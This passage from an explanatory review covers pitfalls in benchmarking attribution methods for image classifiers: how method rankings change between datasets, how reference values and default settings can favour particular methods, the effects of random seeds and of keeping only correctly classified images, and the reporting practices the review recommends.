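The argument is much weaker for rankings. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of images by most scores. A researcher who had rejected DeepSHAP after the easy MNIST test would have discarded the better method for ImageNet. The two tests also used different networks, so the images alone may not explain the reversal.

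Klein and colleagues found that rankings changed little between datasets of the same kind, such as ordinary photographs, aerial images and retina scans, but substantially between kinds of data. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, did poorly on images and 3D volumes but better on point clouds. A test's resemblance to the intended use may therefore matter more than its difficulty.

An artificial image can also be unusually easy or hard for a particular method. In their silhouette experiment, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a reference of zero for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The background was also zero so, like the grey floor in CLEVR-XAI, it could not get any credit. That setting helps on silhouettes, but on a photograph it would hide the importance of an informative black area. In AttributionLab, a black reference made Integrated Gradients fail.

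The brain-scan benchmark may favour some methods in a similar way. Its lesions are bright, and three of the methods used an all-black reference. If a lesion pixel has a value of 0.9, a healthy one has a value of 0.3, and their average gradients are the same, Integrated Gradients gives the lesion pixel three times the score. The artificial lesions imitate white matter hyperintensities, which usually look dark on real T1-weighted MRI scans. On those scans the advantage could become a disadvantage, as it did for several methods when *Feature salience* inverted the colour scale.

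The segmentation step in LIME and KernelSHAP can have the opposite effect. A colour picture of a bird has visible edges between its wings, tail and beak, but a silhouette is a single white area, so the segmented regions can't follow the parts. LIME's low similarity score on silhouettes is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on colour pictures. An evaluator could check this by giving LIME the true outlines of the parts. If the score rose sharply, segmentation caused most of the problem.

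### Random seeds, default settings and selected images

Training the same network with different random seeds can change its attributions. Oliveira and colleagues trained 15 networks for each setting in the brain-scan benchmark and kept the three most accurate. More accurate networks tended to have better maps, so the published results are probably better than those of a typical network. The watermark study trained five networks on each of five random splits of the data and included all 25 in its averages.

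Many benchmarks also use only correctly classified inputs, because a network that gives the wrong answer may not have used the labelled features. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes the model's mistakes, which may be where users most need an explanation. It also favours easy images, especially when every network has to be right. If 30 networks are each 95% accurate and make independent mistakes, all 30 will be right on only 21% of the images (0.95³⁰). In practice, networks often make the same mistakes, so the share would be higher. The brain-scan comparison used 2,371 slices that every network had classified correctly.

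Even on these slices, individual maps ranged from very good to very poor. An average precision of 0.6 could mean that every map is mediocre, or that 60% are perfect and 40% are useless. A doctor looking at a single map would need to know which, so a benchmark should report the spread across images as well as the average.

Default settings can make two methods nearly identical. Oliveira and colleagues used the Captum library's defaults and a single all-black reference for both Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP. With only one reference to average over, Gradient SHAP estimates the same quantity as Integrated Gradients, so similar results from the two methods are not independent evidence.

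Settings can also put a method at a disadvantage. In the silhouette experiment, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 25 samples for KernelSHAP and 1,500 for LIME. KernelSHAP estimates one score per region, so 25 samples could not determine the scores for an image with 40 regions. Other benchmarks, such as XAI-TRIS and CLEVR-XAI, tune the settings to match the labels. Reporting both default and tuned results would show how much a method's score depends on tuning.

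Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions. They trace many disagreements to five choices that often go unstated: how to represent an absent feature, which reference to use, which path to follow from it, how to alter the input, and how to pass credit back through the network. A benchmark paper should also report results for each seed and the number of images it excluded.

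Someone choosing a method for a particular application can run a small benchmark on their own data. Gevaert and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot study to discard inconsistent or redundant scores. The user then compares each method with a simple baseline, such as random values or an edge filter, and counts how often each of the best methods beats the others on the same image. Their ImageNet example used 64 images for the pilot. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the remaining scores but lost clearly on two, so the user would still have to decide which scores mattered for the application.
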